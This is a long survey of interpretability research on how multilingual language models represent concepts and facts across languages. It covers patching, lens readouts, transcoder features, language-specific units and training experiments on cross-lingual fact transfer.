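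Averaging over the five languages may help because it preserves the meaning they share and weakens meanings that only one language adds. For example, the Spanish word "muñeca" can mean a doll or a wrist, but the German, Dutch, Russian and Chinese words for a doll do not also mean a wrist. If this is how the average helps, the activity for a single language contains something beyond the shared concept. The result is strong evidence against fully entangled concepts, but it is compatible with a shared core to which each language adds its own associations.

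Including Chinese among the five source languages may have inflated the gain, because a fifth of the average came from a run in which the model had just read the Chinese word it was supposed to produce. Dumas and colleagues largely avoided this problem in another experiment, where they inserted averaged concepts into a prompt that asked for a definition in English or French instead of a translation. None of the source prompts contained words in the language of the definition.

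A separate language model measured how similar the definitions were to dictionary definitions. The definitions from averaged concepts were about as good as those the tested model wrote when given the word itself, or slightly better. Averaging activity from translation prompts and from definition prompts gave similar results. So the shared part contains enough information both to name a thing and to describe it, and the model does not build it only for translation.

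### Why words may not settle the matter for facts

To translate a word, a model only has to identify the concept, so the concept's associations can differ between languages without affecting the translation. Suppose a model associates its German concept of an emergency number more strongly with 112 and its Japanese one more strongly with 119. An average of the two concepts would probably still yield the correct Chinese phrase for "emergency number", because both are about emergency numbers. The difference would affect the answer only if someone asked which number to call.

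The choice of concepts also makes sharing more likely. The definition experiment used 200 things that are easy to picture, such as a book or a lemon, which are much the same everywhere. Dumas and colleagues say finer tests are needed to find out how far a model can adapt a concept to a language. Questions about unemployment insurance or the proper treatment of a headache are much more likely to expose differences in concepts between languages.

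Factual recall may also follow a different sequence from translation. According to Dumas and colleagues, a study of recall in multilingual models by Fierro and colleagues also found that the language and content of an answer enter at different layers, but in the opposite order. Large parts of the process were still independent of language. The translation experiments are therefore a better guide to what a model can represent than to how it retrieves a fact.

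Schut and colleagues offer two ways to reconcile the English advantage in their steering tests with the averaging result. A model may have several representations of a concept but use only some of them when it generates text. Patching could then reveal a shared representation, even if ordinary text generation relies on one closer to English. The results may also differ because a translation prompt has one correct word, whereas an open-ended sentence can continue in many ways.

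The findings that concepts are shared and that they are English-centred may conflict less than they seem to. Different languages could lead to the same representation of a concept, and that representation could still lie closest to English because most of the training text was English. The steering result would contradict this only if English vectors kept their advantage after accounting for how accurately each language's sentences capture the concept.

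### Newer readouts, in more than one language

The J-lens shows something similar in more recent models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives an example in which Claude is asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small" and answers *da*, the Chinese for "big". In the middle layers, the J-lens showed *da*, the English words "big" and "bigger", and the word "Chinese". "Big" and "bigger" affected the answer, since exchanging their directions for those of "long" and "longer" changed it to the Chinese word for "long".

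An appendix compares three lenses on a multilingual prompt. The logit lens and the J-lens both showed "opposite", then "big" or "large", and finally the Chinese answer. The tuned lens showed the Chinese answer from early on. It learns to predict the model's final output from each layer, so it tends to skip the intermediate steps, and Wendler and colleagues avoided it for this reason. The language of a readout therefore depends partly on the lens.

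The researchers also studied how a model turns a concept into a word in a particular language. They used transcoders, which approximate a feedforward network with many small units, each reading one direction from the residual stream and writing another. They applied the J-lens to the input and output directions of three units. The first unit's input direction corresponded to words for water in several languages, including English, Portuguese and French, and to common French words such as "avec" and "dans". Its output direction corresponded to "eau", the French for "water", and to fragments that begin with "ea". The other two units showed the same pattern for "amour" (love) and "jeu" (game).

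These units fit the shared-concept account well. Each takes as input a meaning that appears in several languages, of which English is only one, and a sign that the text is French, then produces the beginning of the French word. But three hand-picked examples cannot show how much of Claude's translation works this way, and all three involve simple words with close equivalents.

The readouts can also include other languages when the text is in English. When Claude Opus 4.5 read fabricated search results, the J-lens showed "fake", "fraud" and "injection" along with a Chinese character for "fake". In another test, a model unexpectedly replied in Russian to an English message from a distressed user. An automated investigator applied the J-lens to the early part of the message and found "only generic multilingual concept translations", with nothing specific to Russian.

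Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?*, studied Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni, which processes sound as well as text. They gave it 948 audio clips with English questions and applied the logit lens, not the J-lens, at the positions that represent the sound. Across more than 860,000 combinations of position and middle layer, and counting only real words, the top word was English in 52.6% of cases and Chinese in 38.5%. No other language exceeded 4.3%.

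Common Chinese tokens can rank high in a readout whatever the input, so Fan and colleagues checked whether the Chinese words matched the sounds. The Chinese word for "music" reached the top in 30% of the music clips but only 6% of the others. Chinese words for "bird" were 9 to 20 times as common with birdsong as without it. The Chinese readouts therefore reflect the audio.

Fan and colleagues conclude that the model forms a language-neutral concept and that the lens labels it with whichever token is nearest. The figures would also fit a model centred on two languages instead of one. This second reading has some support from Zhong and colleagues (cited by Schut and colleagues), who found that two models trained on a large amount of Japanese leaned towards Japanese in their middle layers. If models lean towards English, the cause is probably their training text and not anything about English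 itself.

### Why an English word can rank first

The ranking of words in a readout also depends on properties of the vocabulary that have nothing to do with how the model represents a meaning. A lens scores each token by multiplying the activity by that token's vector:

score = length of the activity × length of the token's vector × cosine of the angle between them

The vectors for "big" and *da* probably point in similar directions, because they express the same meaning and differ mainly in language. But their lengths may differ, and English tokens could have longer vectors simply because they are more common. Suppose the activity has a length of 10 and its angle with each vector has a cosine of 0.5. If the vector for "big" has a length of 1.2 and the one for *da* has a length of 1, their scores are 6 and 5. After softmax, "big" is 2.7 times as probable as *da*, even though the activity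 points equally towards both.

This bias would affect any study that looks only at the top few words. It would also weaken the evidence from the antonym example, because the directions for "big" and *da* probably overlap, so changing one would also change the other. Researchers have not established that these models have the bias, but they could test for it by giving all token vectors the same length. The bias could explain why the lens shows "big" instead of *da*, but not why it shows "big" instead of "green".

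The J-lens may have its own bias from the thousand texts used to compute its averages. A language-neutral concept of bigness would make the model more likely to output "big" in an English text and *da* in a Chinese one. If most of the texts were in English, the average would link the concept mainly to the English word. Computing the lens from Chinese texts alone and applying it to the same activity would show how much the choice of texts matters.

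A fixed preference for English tokens cannot fully explain Wendler and colleagues' results, in which English led in the middle layers and Chinese led at the end. Something must move the activity towards Chinese in the last layers, but the patching experiments suggest that the model determines its output language earlier. In the smallest Llama 2 model, the last position carries the output language from about layer 12, before it carries the concept. The instruction to write Chinese is therefore already present when the lens shows "flower", but it does not raise the scores of Chinese tokens until later. So an English word in the middle layers is not a sign that the model has selected English as its output language and must translate afterwards.

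Readouts also cover only part of a model's activity. In the Claude study, the word directions that the J-lens picked out at any one time accounted for no more than 10% of the variation in the residual stream. That part matters a great deal for some tasks, but associations that depend on the language could lie in the rest, so a readout of English words is not evidence against them.

For factual questions, the words that appear with a concept may be better evidence than the language in which a lens shows it. If a lens showed "emergency" and "number" in English when the ambulance question was asked in Japanese, any of the three hypotheses could still be right. But if 119 appeared with the concept before any sign of a country, that would favour a Japanese concept, while an early 911 would suggest an English-centred one. If Japan appeared first and 119 only afterwards, the model would more likely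 have combined a shared concept with a country.

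## What inside a model is tied to one language?

Researchers use the term "language feature" for different things. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) compares two projects that look for such features. One removes them so that a search system can match a query to documents in any language, and the other uses them to control which language a model writes in. Neither use requires the features to carry any meaning beyond the language itself.

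A part of a model that responds to only one language could be encoding which language is in use, detecting a word form, or representing a concept whose content depends on the language. Most of the evidence concerns the first two.

### Language identity in every layer

In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (2026) tested whether a model's activity can be used to identify the language of its input. They used Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, a small model with 16 layers. For each layer, they averaged the activity over all the tokens in a sentence and trained a simple classifier to identify the language, using 5,000 sentences in each of about 200 languages. The classifier's F1 score, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.91 at the first layer and never fell below 0.88. The classifier did about as well on the middle layers, which many researchers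 describe as language-neutral, as on the last one.

Sentences with the same content also grouped by language. In the first, middle and last layers, 98–99% of Portuguese, Spanish and French sentences from the European Parliament lay closest to the average for their own language. Models could still share concepts across languages. If a model's activity is a concept part plus a language part, averaging thousands of sentences cancels out most of their differences in content and leaves the language part. Each sentence would then lie closest to its own language's average even if its concept part were identical in all three languages. Martins and Dunn accept that the middle layers may also contain language-neutral concepts.

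The classifier was probably detecting the writing system in part. It identified Thai, the only language in the test with Thai script, almost perfectly. Its score for Hindi, which shares the Devanagari script with several other languages in the test, was only 0.74–0.77.

### Breaking a computation into features

A classifier can show that information is present in a model, but not how the model uses it. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the cross-layer transcoder, which helps researchers trace the steps of a computation. Like the transcoders in the Claude study, it approximates the model's feedforward networks with many small units, called features. Only a few features are active at a time, so a feature is more likely to have one recognisable meaning than a neuron, which often responds to a mixture of unrelated things.

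Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feedforward output of that layer and every later one:

features at layer j = threshold(encoder for layer j × residual stream at layer j)

estimated output at layer k = sum over all layers j up to k of (decoder from j to k × features at layer j)

The threshold sets weak activations to zero. Training adjusts the encoders and decoders to bring the estimated outputs close to the real ones, and penalizes having many features active at once. A sparse autoencoder is a simpler, related method that breaks the activity at a single point in the model into features instead of imitating a computation.

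For a given prompt, researchers can then calculate an attribution graph, which shows how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the final word scores. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG)". The graph had three main paths, which ran from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features for their first letters to the answer.

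The method has important gaps. The graph does not explain why attention moved information from one word to another. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the feedforward networks of an 18-layer model with their largest transcoder, the most likely next word stayed the same on only about half of their test prompts. A transcoder can also reach the right output by a different route from the model's, because a feature can write to many layers at once and may skip a step that the model performs. Researchers therefore have to check a graph by changing the features in the original model.

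### Shared features in the middle, language features at the end

In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) used this method on their own models. They trained four 12-layer models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the training text, and the other languages shared the rest equally. They trained a fifth model without English.

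To measure how multilingual a feature is, the researchers counted the text sequences that activated it in each language. If p is a language's share of the total, then

multilingual score = −(sum of p × log p over the five languages) / log 5

A feature that responds only to German scores 0. One that responds equally often to German and French scores 0.43, and one that responds equally to all five languages scores 1.

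The average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the end. The pattern was the same for every training mixture, including the one without English, so a model does not need English to develop shared features. The shared middle layers could still lean towards English when it dominates the training text. A set of smaller models with only four layers did not show the pattern.

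The early and late layers were language-specific for different reasons. Many early features responded to a single token, so they detected word forms. The late layers contained a few features that were active on 50–100% of tokens in one language. These features were active whatever the text was about, so they cannot represent a particular meaning and almost certainly indicate which language the text is in.

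English had fewer of these features than the other languages. *LangFIR* (2026), which applied sparse autoencoders to Llama 3.1 8B, typically identified fewer than five language-specific features per language, and consistently fewer for English. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that English is the default output and needs less of a signal. *LangFIR* suggests that general concepts may be mixed up with English representations, which would make purely English features hard to isolate. The second explanation would give English a special role in the content of concepts, but a count of features cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

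Harrasse and colleagues also report that the language-specific features of different languages overlap by 77–89%. These figures are hard to interpret because they define a feature as specific to a language only if at least half of the sequences that activate it come from that language. A feature could therefore be specific to two languages only if exactly half came from each.

To test what the late features do, the researchers set one language's features to zero and added the features that were active for a translation of the prompt. The word in the new language rose considerably in the model's ranking, but it usually reached the top only after the researchers changed other features or tuned the strength of the intervention. The late features therefore help determine the output language, but not alone.

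Three of the study's examples concern the content of concepts more directly. In the first, the prompt was "The opposite of 'men' is" and its equivalent in each language. One group of features, for men and women, favoured the correct answer, while another favoured copying "men" from the prompt. When the model trained on 90% English text was given the Arabic version, the men-and-women group was missing from the graph, and the model answered incorrectly. Adding the group made the model produce the correct word.

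The two answers compete in a sense, but neither depends on a language-specific concept. The language of the question seems to affect how strongly it activates a shared concept. Harrasse and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the tokenizer, which splits many Arabic words into meaningless fragments. Words split into more fragments had weaker links to the features needed for the answer. The researchers tried intervention strengths of up to 30 in either direction and chose the ones that worked best, which weakens the evidence from the intervention.

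The second example is the Arabic word "qalb" (heart). In the model with 20% English, some features connected it to an older sense of change or transformation, which the English word lacks. This could be a difference in content, but the Arabic verb for turning something over has the same root letters, so the features may just be responding to the spelling.

In the third, Llama 3.2 1B completed "The best dish is" with food appropriate to the language of the prompt, much as the emergency numbers varied by language, even though the middle layers again contained mostly shared features. Both findings fit a model that combines a shared concept of a dish with a language signal. But the multilingual score only measures which languages activate a feature, so a feature for "dish" could be active in all five languages and still lead to different foods, depending on what else is active.

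### Switching the output language

Researchers can also control the output language without identifying any features. *Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* (2025) works with the numbers, or dimensions, that make up the residual stream. The researchers ran 50 sentences in a language such as Japanese through a model and averaged the activity separately at a middle layer and at the last layer. They selected the 400 dimensions (8–10% of the total) that differed most between the two averages.

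Next, they gave the model an English sentence with the instruction to translate it into "a target language", without naming one. At a single layer, they overwrote the selected dimensions and left the rest alone:

new value = strength × average last-layer value for Japanese text

Across French, German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese, this produced the intended language 91.1% of the time in Llama 2 7B, 96.9% in Llama 2 13B and 93.9% in Llama 3.1 8B. It worked only 55.6% of the time in Aya 23 8B, a model designed to be multilingual.

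The outputs were recognisable translations, so most of the meaning must have survived. As with Dumas and colleagues' patching, the language could change while the concept stayed largely the same. But stronger interventions produced more literal translations. In one example, the model translated "chain" in "chain store" with the Chinese word for a metal chain. Scores on a question-answering test also fell, with Llama 2 7B dropping from 51.1 out of 100 in English without the intervention to 20.5 when steered into German, Spanish or Chinese. It is unclear how much of the drop came from damage to the content, because the model was instructed to copy its answer from an English passage, but the scoring required an answer in another language.

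Many of the dimensions are not specific to one language. In Llama 2 7B, French and Japanese shared 88 of their 400 dimensions, although two random selections would share only about 39. Some of the dimensions may therefore be involved in producing output in any language. Chinese and Japanese shared 193. The two languages are unrelated but have many written characters in common, so the script may partly explain the overlap.

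It is also doubtful whether the features researchers label with a language make up the whole language signal. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) selected sentences that a model translated well in one direction and badly in the other. They copied the model's activity at the last position of the prompt from the successful run into the failing one and, for comparison, did the same with activity from a successful run on an unrelated sentence. If the unrelated sentence has the same effect, the effect cannot come from the content of the sentence being translated.

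In Google's Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, copying the activity at layer 16 often switched the output to English, whether it came from the matching sentence or the unrelated one. The matching sentence had a clear advantage only from layer 17. The pattern was similar for multiple-choice reading questions. Copying from the same question in a language where the model had answered correctly gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17, while copying from an unrelated question left accuracy near the 25% expected from guessing. In two other models, the output also switched to English one layer before the content carried over, though the stages were less distinct in Llama 3.1 8B.

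Qian and Scherrer then tried to reproduce the switch in Gemma with features from sparse autoencoders. They removed the features for one language, added those for English, or did both. Copying whole activations had put 76–97% of the outputs into English, but changing the features put only 0–5% into English, no more than without any intervention. Features distinguished the closely related Swedish and Norwegian Nynorsk well, but even copying the whole activation at the last position rarely switched the output between them. So a feature can indicate a language without controlling the output, which can instead depend on something that doesn't appear as a recognisable feature. The researchers changed only the last position, so other positions may carry the missing signal.

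### Units that follow the script

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, tested whether the parts of a model that appear to respond to a language actually respond to its writing system. They looked for units, either neurons or sparse autoencoder features, that were active mainly in one language or a few. Then they converted texts in languages such as Hindi and Chinese into the Latin alphabet, which changed the script but not the words or their order, and repeated the search.

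The two scripts had few units in common, whereas most units should have been the same in both if they represented Hindi as a language. Verma and colleagues divided the number of units in both sets by the number in either, and in Llama 3.2 1B the result was typically below 0.3. Even removing the accents from the romanised text produced a largely different set. The romanised text did not activate the English units either, so the Latin alphabet alone did not make the model treat it as English.

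Shuffling the words in each sentence had much less effect. The overlap between the original and shuffled text often exceeded 0.7 for languages with a distinctive script. Most of these units therefore respond to words and characters rather than to sentence structure.

The researchers also changed the units' activity and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. In English text, setting the units that were active only in the original script to their average Hindi activity raised perplexity by 50%. In Hindi text, setting them to their average English activity lowered perplexity by 69%, but only because the model switched to fluent English. The same replacements changed perplexity by only about 5% for units that stayed active when the text was romanised. The effect on Hindi varied between models, and in Llama 3 8B perplexity rose almost eightfold. These results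 suggest a language signal that depends heavily on word form.

Verma and colleagues go further than their evidence when they conclude that models process different scripts through separate internal spaces and do not develop a fully unified representation of meaning. Their method selects units that favour particular languages and discards units active in all of them, which is where shared concepts would be. Larger models could translate romanised text fairly well, so its meaning must have reached the output. Romanised and native-script text could activate different units and still activate the same concept.

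Asking a factual question in two scripts could also separate the effect of script from that of language. If a model answers 119 to the ambulance question in ordinary Japanese but not in romanised Japanese, the difference would come from the writing system, because the language and meaning of the question are the same.

### What a second language does to English concepts

*Double Trouble* provides stronger evidence about content because its main comparison uses only English words. The script, word forms and input language are the same for every model, so they cannot explain any differences between the models.

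The researchers trained 40 models with 310 million parameters each, using the same design, tokenizer and training method. The bilingual models learned English and one of eight other languages: Chinese, French, Persian, Dutch, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Indonesian or German. They trained for 1,500 steps, or about 50 million tokens, in each language. The text was mostly suitable for children and included conversations, books and film subtitles.

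Each model arranges its concepts in its own arbitrary coordinates, so two models cannot be compared number by number. The researchers therefore used 3,000 common English words to find the rotation that best matched one model's activity to the other's. A rotation leaves the distances and angles within each model unchanged. They then applied this rotation to 1,000 English concepts they had not used to find it, including foods, festivals and family terms.

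Finally, they measured where each concept lay along 50 contrasts, such as red and white, rice and bread, or individualism and collectivism. A contrast is a line that runs from one word to the other. For each contrast,

disagreement = average over the 1,000 concepts of |position in model A − position in model B|

excess = disagreement between an English-only and a bilingual model − average disagreement between English-only models with different random seeds

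The random seed sets a model's starting numbers, so comparing two English-only models with different seeds measures how much positions vary by chance. Suppose an English-only model places "wedding dress" 2 units towards white and a model that also learned Chinese places it at 1.5. These positions differ by 0.5. If positions in two English-only models typically differ by 0.4, the excess over chance is 0.1.

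Because a bilingual model spends part of its training on another language, it cannot match an English-only model in both training length and amount of English, so the researchers matched one at a time. They also repeated each comparison with different English documents for the two models, in case shared documents had made them look more alike. The last column compares the excess with the average disagreement between English-only models, which was 2.258 after 1,500 steps and 3.204 after 3,000.

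| What was equal | English documents | Median excess | Excess relative to seed variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of English | Same | 0.16 | 7% |
| Amount of English | Different | 0.18 | 8% |
| Total training | Same | 0.53 | 17% |
| Total training | Different | 0.32 | 10% |

The excess was positive in all 32 comparisons, one for each language under each of the four conditions. It was already present after 500 steps and remained when the researchers aligned the models in other ways. It was close to zero in the vectors for the input tokens and largest, on average, in the middle layers. So the models began with similar representations of the words and diverged as they processed them. The same concept could also move towards opposite ends of a contrast depending on the second language.

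The effect is consistent but small. Most of the disagreement between an English-only and a bilingual model also occurs between two English-only models. When the amount of English was equal, the median extra disagreement was no larger than the standard deviation among the English-only comparisons (0.182), which came from only three pairs of models. A second measure, which compares each concept's 25 nearest neighbours, rose only from 0.772 to 0.787.

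The 32 comparisons are not independent either. Each bilingual model appears in more than one of them, and many share the same English-only model, so an unusual English-only model could raise the excess for several languages. Each bilingual condition also had only one random seed. The results are good evidence of a general effect but much weaker evidence about any particular language.

That effect may have little to do with culture. The researchers also tested 100 everyday physical words, such as names for body parts, which they expected to vary less between languages, but the average excess for these words was higher, at 0.483 compared with 0.386 for the main set. Learning another language seems to rearrange English concepts broadly, and the wedding dress illustrates what such a change could look like. Some of the rearrangement might occur with any additional training material, such as computer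 code. Testing a model trained on English and code would show how much of the excess requires a second human language.

### From a shifted concept to a different answer

If a bilingual model had one concept for both languages, we would expect the English concept to shift. For example, a model with a single representation of a wedding dress would learn it from both English and Chinese text, so the concept could end up somewhere between white and red. If the concepts were fully separate, Chinese text should have less influence on the English one.

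This explanation fits the finding that the shift was largest in the middle layers, where Harrasse and colleagues found the most multilingual features, though the two studies used different models. But separate concepts could also shift each other, since they would still have to fit into the same limited number of dimensions. *Double Trouble* mentions competition for the same parameters as one possible cause, alongside differences in word meaning and in which words appear together, but its controls cannot separate these causes.

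To find separate concepts, researchers would have to compare two languages within one model. They could measure whether "wedding dress" and its Chinese equivalent fall at different points between red and white, after removing the part of the model's activity that only identifies the language. *Double Trouble* repeated its measurements in the other languages, but it compared each bilingual model with a model trained on that language alone.

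The researchers also did not measure what the models wrote. A concept can shift without changing the answer. If "white" has a score of 5 and "red" a score of 2, the model will still most likely answer "white" after a shift that brings the scores to 4.5 and 2.5. A shift of the same size could reverse the answer if the two scores had been almost equal. An emergency number is also a more specific association than a position between two contrasting words, and a model might store the number separately for each language even if the concept of an ambulance hardly differs. To test whether a shift in a concept affects a factual answer, researchers would need to move the concept in the bilingual model back to its position in the English-only model and see whether the answer changes.

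## When does training produce separate versions of the same fact?

Training determines whether a model learns one version of a fact or a separate version for each language. This is hard to study in large models because researchers rarely know which facts appeared in which languages in the training text. In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by inventing both the facts and the languages.

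### One fact in two languages and another in one

The facts were the birth city, birth year, death city and death year of fictional people. Each language was a set of sentence templates built from random words, and the two languages shared only the names, cities and years. The models were tiny, typically with six layers and about 2 million parameters.

Two people from one of the datasets illustrate the test. In language A, "1922 cel 117 Aaliyah Anderson top Barcel Sheffield" means that Anderson was born in Sheffield. In language B, the same fact is "Aaliyah Anderson hat Aust meet V from Wh Sheffield". The training data includes both versions of this fact, but it includes Aubrey Griffin's birthplace, Portland, only in language A.

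The model might treat the two phrases for "was born in" as equivalent and store Anderson's birthplace, Sheffield, once, or it might store Sheffield separately for each phrase. It answers correctly in both languages either way, so this example can't show how the model stores facts. Griffin's birthplace is a better test because the model has never seen it stated in language B. If both phrases produce the same internal activity, the model can still complete the language B sentence with Portland. If they don't, it has no language B version of the fact and must guess.

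Blum and colleagues trained many models, varying the share of facts that appeared in both languages from 0% to 30%. Accuracy on facts like Griffin's birthplace was above 99% when they tested the models in the original language, using a template that the model had not seen with that fact. In the other language, accuracy ranged from 40% to 100%, depending on the model.

They then compared the activity in the residual stream just before the city or year. For facts that appeared in both languages, they calculated

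unification score = average of (similarity between sentences in different languages ÷ similarity between sentences in the same language)

Suppose two language A sentences about Anderson's birthplace have a similarity of 0.9. If a language A sentence and a language B sentence have a similarity of 0.45, the score is 0.5. If their similarity is also 0.9, the score is 1.

Across training runs, the score correlated at 0.97 with accuracy in the other language. Models that transferred facts poorly went through an early phase in which their activity grouped sentences by language instead of by meaning. Blum and colleagues conclude that facts transfer only if a model develops unified representations early in training.

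The correlation is very strong, but the researchers changed the training data, not the activity itself. Having more facts in both languages raised both the score and the accuracy, so the higher score may not have caused the higher accuracy. A high score is also meaningless on its own, since an untrained model scores about 1 because its activity does not yet separate the languages.

### When the language is a useful clue

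Blum and colleagues identify two properties of the training data that make a model more likely to represent the same fact separately in each language. Informativeness is how much the language of a sentence helps to predict the answer. Extractability is how easily the model can identify that language. A model that learns to use the language as a clue before it learns the facts tends to build separate representations.

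Suppose the training text in language A mentions 30 people born in Portland and 10 born in Edmonton, and the text in language B has the reverse. A model that knows nothing about individual people can be right 75% of the time by guessing Portland in A and Edmonton in B. If we add 20 Edmonton births to A and 20 Portland births to B, the language no longer helps the model guess. If we instead add the 20 Portland births to A and the 20 Edmonton births to B, the same guesses are right 83% of the time.

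The researchers did this with their own data. They added the same new facts in both versions and changed only the language they appeared in. Transfer was worst when the additions made the language more informative. Balancing the languages improved transfer even when no fact appeared in both.

One experiment tested extractability by using single characters instead of whole words as tokens, so that a model had to read further to recognise the language. With the same facts and tokenizer, transfer was better when the templates of both languages were in lower case than when one language was in capitals. Adding more templates, which made them harder to group into languages, also improved transfer, but ten times as many facts or ten times as much training did not.

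Separation can also affect some facts and not others. One model transferred years perfectly but not cities. There were 100 cities but only 20 birth years and 30 death years, so each city appeared less often and was more likely to be split unevenly between the languages by chance. That may explain the difference, since the languages were equally easy to tell apart in both cases.

The evidence from real languages is more mixed. Four openly available models with 3 to 7 billion parameters gave answers more consistent with their English ones in languages that shared more tokens with English, with an average correlation of 0.69. But when the source language was Japanese or Chinese, shared vocabulary explained less than 1% of the variation in accuracy. Blum and colleagues' models also had the advantage that every name and city was spelled the same in both languages, which is often not true of real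 languages.

Unlike the ambulance number, an invented fact such as Griffin's birthplace has one correct answer, so using the language as a clue is a mistake. A question in Japanese about emergency numbers usually calls for 119, so training should encourage a model to use the language. Blum and colleagues accept that this can be useful for culture-specific questions. Their experiments don't produce competing answers, however. A model with separate representations has two matching versions of Anderson's birthplace but only one of Griffin's, so it gets Griffin's wrong in language B because it has no version in that language, not because a stronger version wins.

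### Testing transfer with real text

In Blum and colleagues' models, transfer improved as more facts appeared in both languages, but adding translations to the training text had little lasting effect on shared representations in a study of larger models. Leino and Tiedemann (2026), in *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, trained four English–Finnish models with 1.4 billion parameters each, in which translated sentence pairs made up 0%, 1%, 2% or 5% of the training text. The translations may have sped up sharing early in training, but all four models ended up with similarly shared representations in their middle layers.

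This conflicts with the small-model results less than it seems to. A model trained without translated pairs can still learn the same fact from unrelated English and Finnish texts. Even the 0% model's training data included some text from the same collection of translations, though not as pairs. Leino and Tiedemann also compared whole sentences and did not test whether a fact learned in one language was available in the other.

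Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*. They continued training a 572-million-parameter English model on Persian text from which they had removed information about the subjects of 500 facts. They then asked the model to choose each answer from five plausible options. The English-only model got 26.0% right in Persian, which is a better baseline than the 20% expected from guessing.

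| Persian training text | Correct in Persian | Correct in Persian when also correct in English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 27.5% |
| Complete | 46.6% | 59.7% |
| Without sentences containing both subject and answer | 40.0% | 48.9% |
| Without any sentence naming the subject | 32.4% | 39.9% |
| Without a similar amount of unrelated text | 47.2% | 61.6% |

Without any Persian sentences about the subject, the model could use only a limited share of its English knowledge. The last row shows that having less text did not cause the loss. Transfer was somewhat better for subjects common in English, but even those with 1 to 10 million mentions reached only 51%, compared with 82% when the Persian text was complete.

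Removing the subject also removed its Persian name, so the model might have a shared version of the fact but fail to recognise who the question is about. Oji and colleagues tried to restore the names in neutral sentences, but accuracy fell further, to 28.0%. The repetitive sentences may themselves have lowered accuracy, so this result doesn't rule out a failure to recognise the names. Oji and colleagues did not examine the model's internal activity, and low transfer alone cannot show that it had separate representations.

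Other work suggests that one model can acquire different facts in different ways. *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models* (2024) divided the facts in mBERT, an older model, into those represented independently, those shared between languages and those transferred from one language to another. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reported that OLMo-7B learned facts mainly based on how often they appeared in its training data, regardless of language. Some rarer facts in other languages transferred from English, especially those involving names.

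### From Spanish earthquakes to English ones

Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, studied how representations change during ordinary training by examining checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved along the way. The checkpoints came from two BLOOM models, with 560 million and 7.1 billion parameters, and a smaller model of their own. They propose that a model first learns separate representations for translations such as "house" and "casa", then merges them because it has limited capacity. They call this merging compression.

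For the smaller BLOOM model, they first trained classifiers to identify the language from the activity at a single token. Early in training, the classifiers were accurate at every layer. By step 400,000, accuracy had fallen to 57% in the first layer. It also dipped in the middle layers and recovered towards the last ones. Martins and Dunn found no such dip in Llama 3.2 1B, but they averaged the activity over whole sentences, which makes the language much easier to identify.

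Riemenschneider and Frank then looked for neurons that responded to each of 200 concepts, including earthquake and joy. For each concept and language, they selected the 500 neurons whose activity best distinguished sentences with the concept from sentences without it. The overlap between languages grew during training, mostly in the middle layers, until an average pair of languages shared about a sixth of these neurons.

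They also took the neurons they had found with Spanish sentences, set them to their typical activity for the concept, and let the model write without a prompt. At training step 10,000, activating the earthquake neurons made the model write about earthquakes in Spanish. At step 400,000, the model still wrote about earthquakes, but mostly in English. The neurons no longer determined the output language, so the model could express the concept in whichever language it was most likely to generate.

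This is good evidence that the representations became less tied to a language, but weaker evidence that the model first had a separate Spanish concept of an earthquake. Early neurons may have just detected Spanish words, since at step 1,000 the most selective neurons were concentrated in the first layer, where word forms matter most. The researchers also translated all their test sentences from English, so the sentences would not reveal associations found only in Spanish text. The sequence did not hold for every language either, since neurons found with Swahili sentences did not produce Swahili at any checkpoint.

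### Shared concepts at the first checkpoint

*When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) found little sign of a separate stage. The researchers applied Dumas and colleagues' patching method to 26 checkpoints of EuroLLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained mainly on European languages. In one test, the model had to translate the French word for "triumph" into English. The researchers tried to make it write "curtain" instead by patching in an average representation of CURTAIN, taken from translations between other languages such as Finnish and Polish.

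Across checkpoints, the model usually translated the patched concept at least as accurately as the same word without patching. The researchers also tried patching in activity from a prompt that only repeated the English word. This English patch had an early advantage when the output was English, but the average over other languages was close. It was no better or slightly worse for Chinese and Russian output. Körner and colleagues conclude that language-specific concept spaces "do not strongly precede" shared ones.

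However, the first EuroLLM checkpoint came after about 48 billion tokens, and a model can change a lot before then. In *Copy First, Translate Later*, Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the same size on nine languages and saved it every 185 million tokens. At first, the model often copied a word instead of translating it. After about 11 billion tokens, it began to translate words that share no tokens with their translations.

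They also combined the middle layers from earlier checkpoints with the first and last layers of the final one. With the middle layers from the checkpoint at 18.8 billion tokens, the combined model reached 90% of the final model's translation performance. The middle layers could therefore support translation before this was visible in the model's own output. By this account, an early failure to translate does not mean that the languages have separate concepts, because the layers that read the word or produce the answer may still be underdeveloped. The whole run ended before 48 billion tokens, so a similar change in EuroLLM could have happened before its first checkpoint.

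### What better translations reflect

In Dumas and colleagues' experiments, averaging a concept's representation over several languages made translation more accurate. Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues had native speakers examine the EuroLLM outputs and found that some of these gains do not reflect better translation ability.

One cause is that some words have several meanings, and averaging can remove a meaning that only one language adds. The French "avocat" can mean a lawyer or an avocado. The model answered "avocado" without patching, but patching in the average produced the expected answer, "attorney". For the Spanish "mañana", patching changed the answer from "morning" to "tomorrow". Both are valid translations, so a change in the score would reflect only which one the dataset listed.

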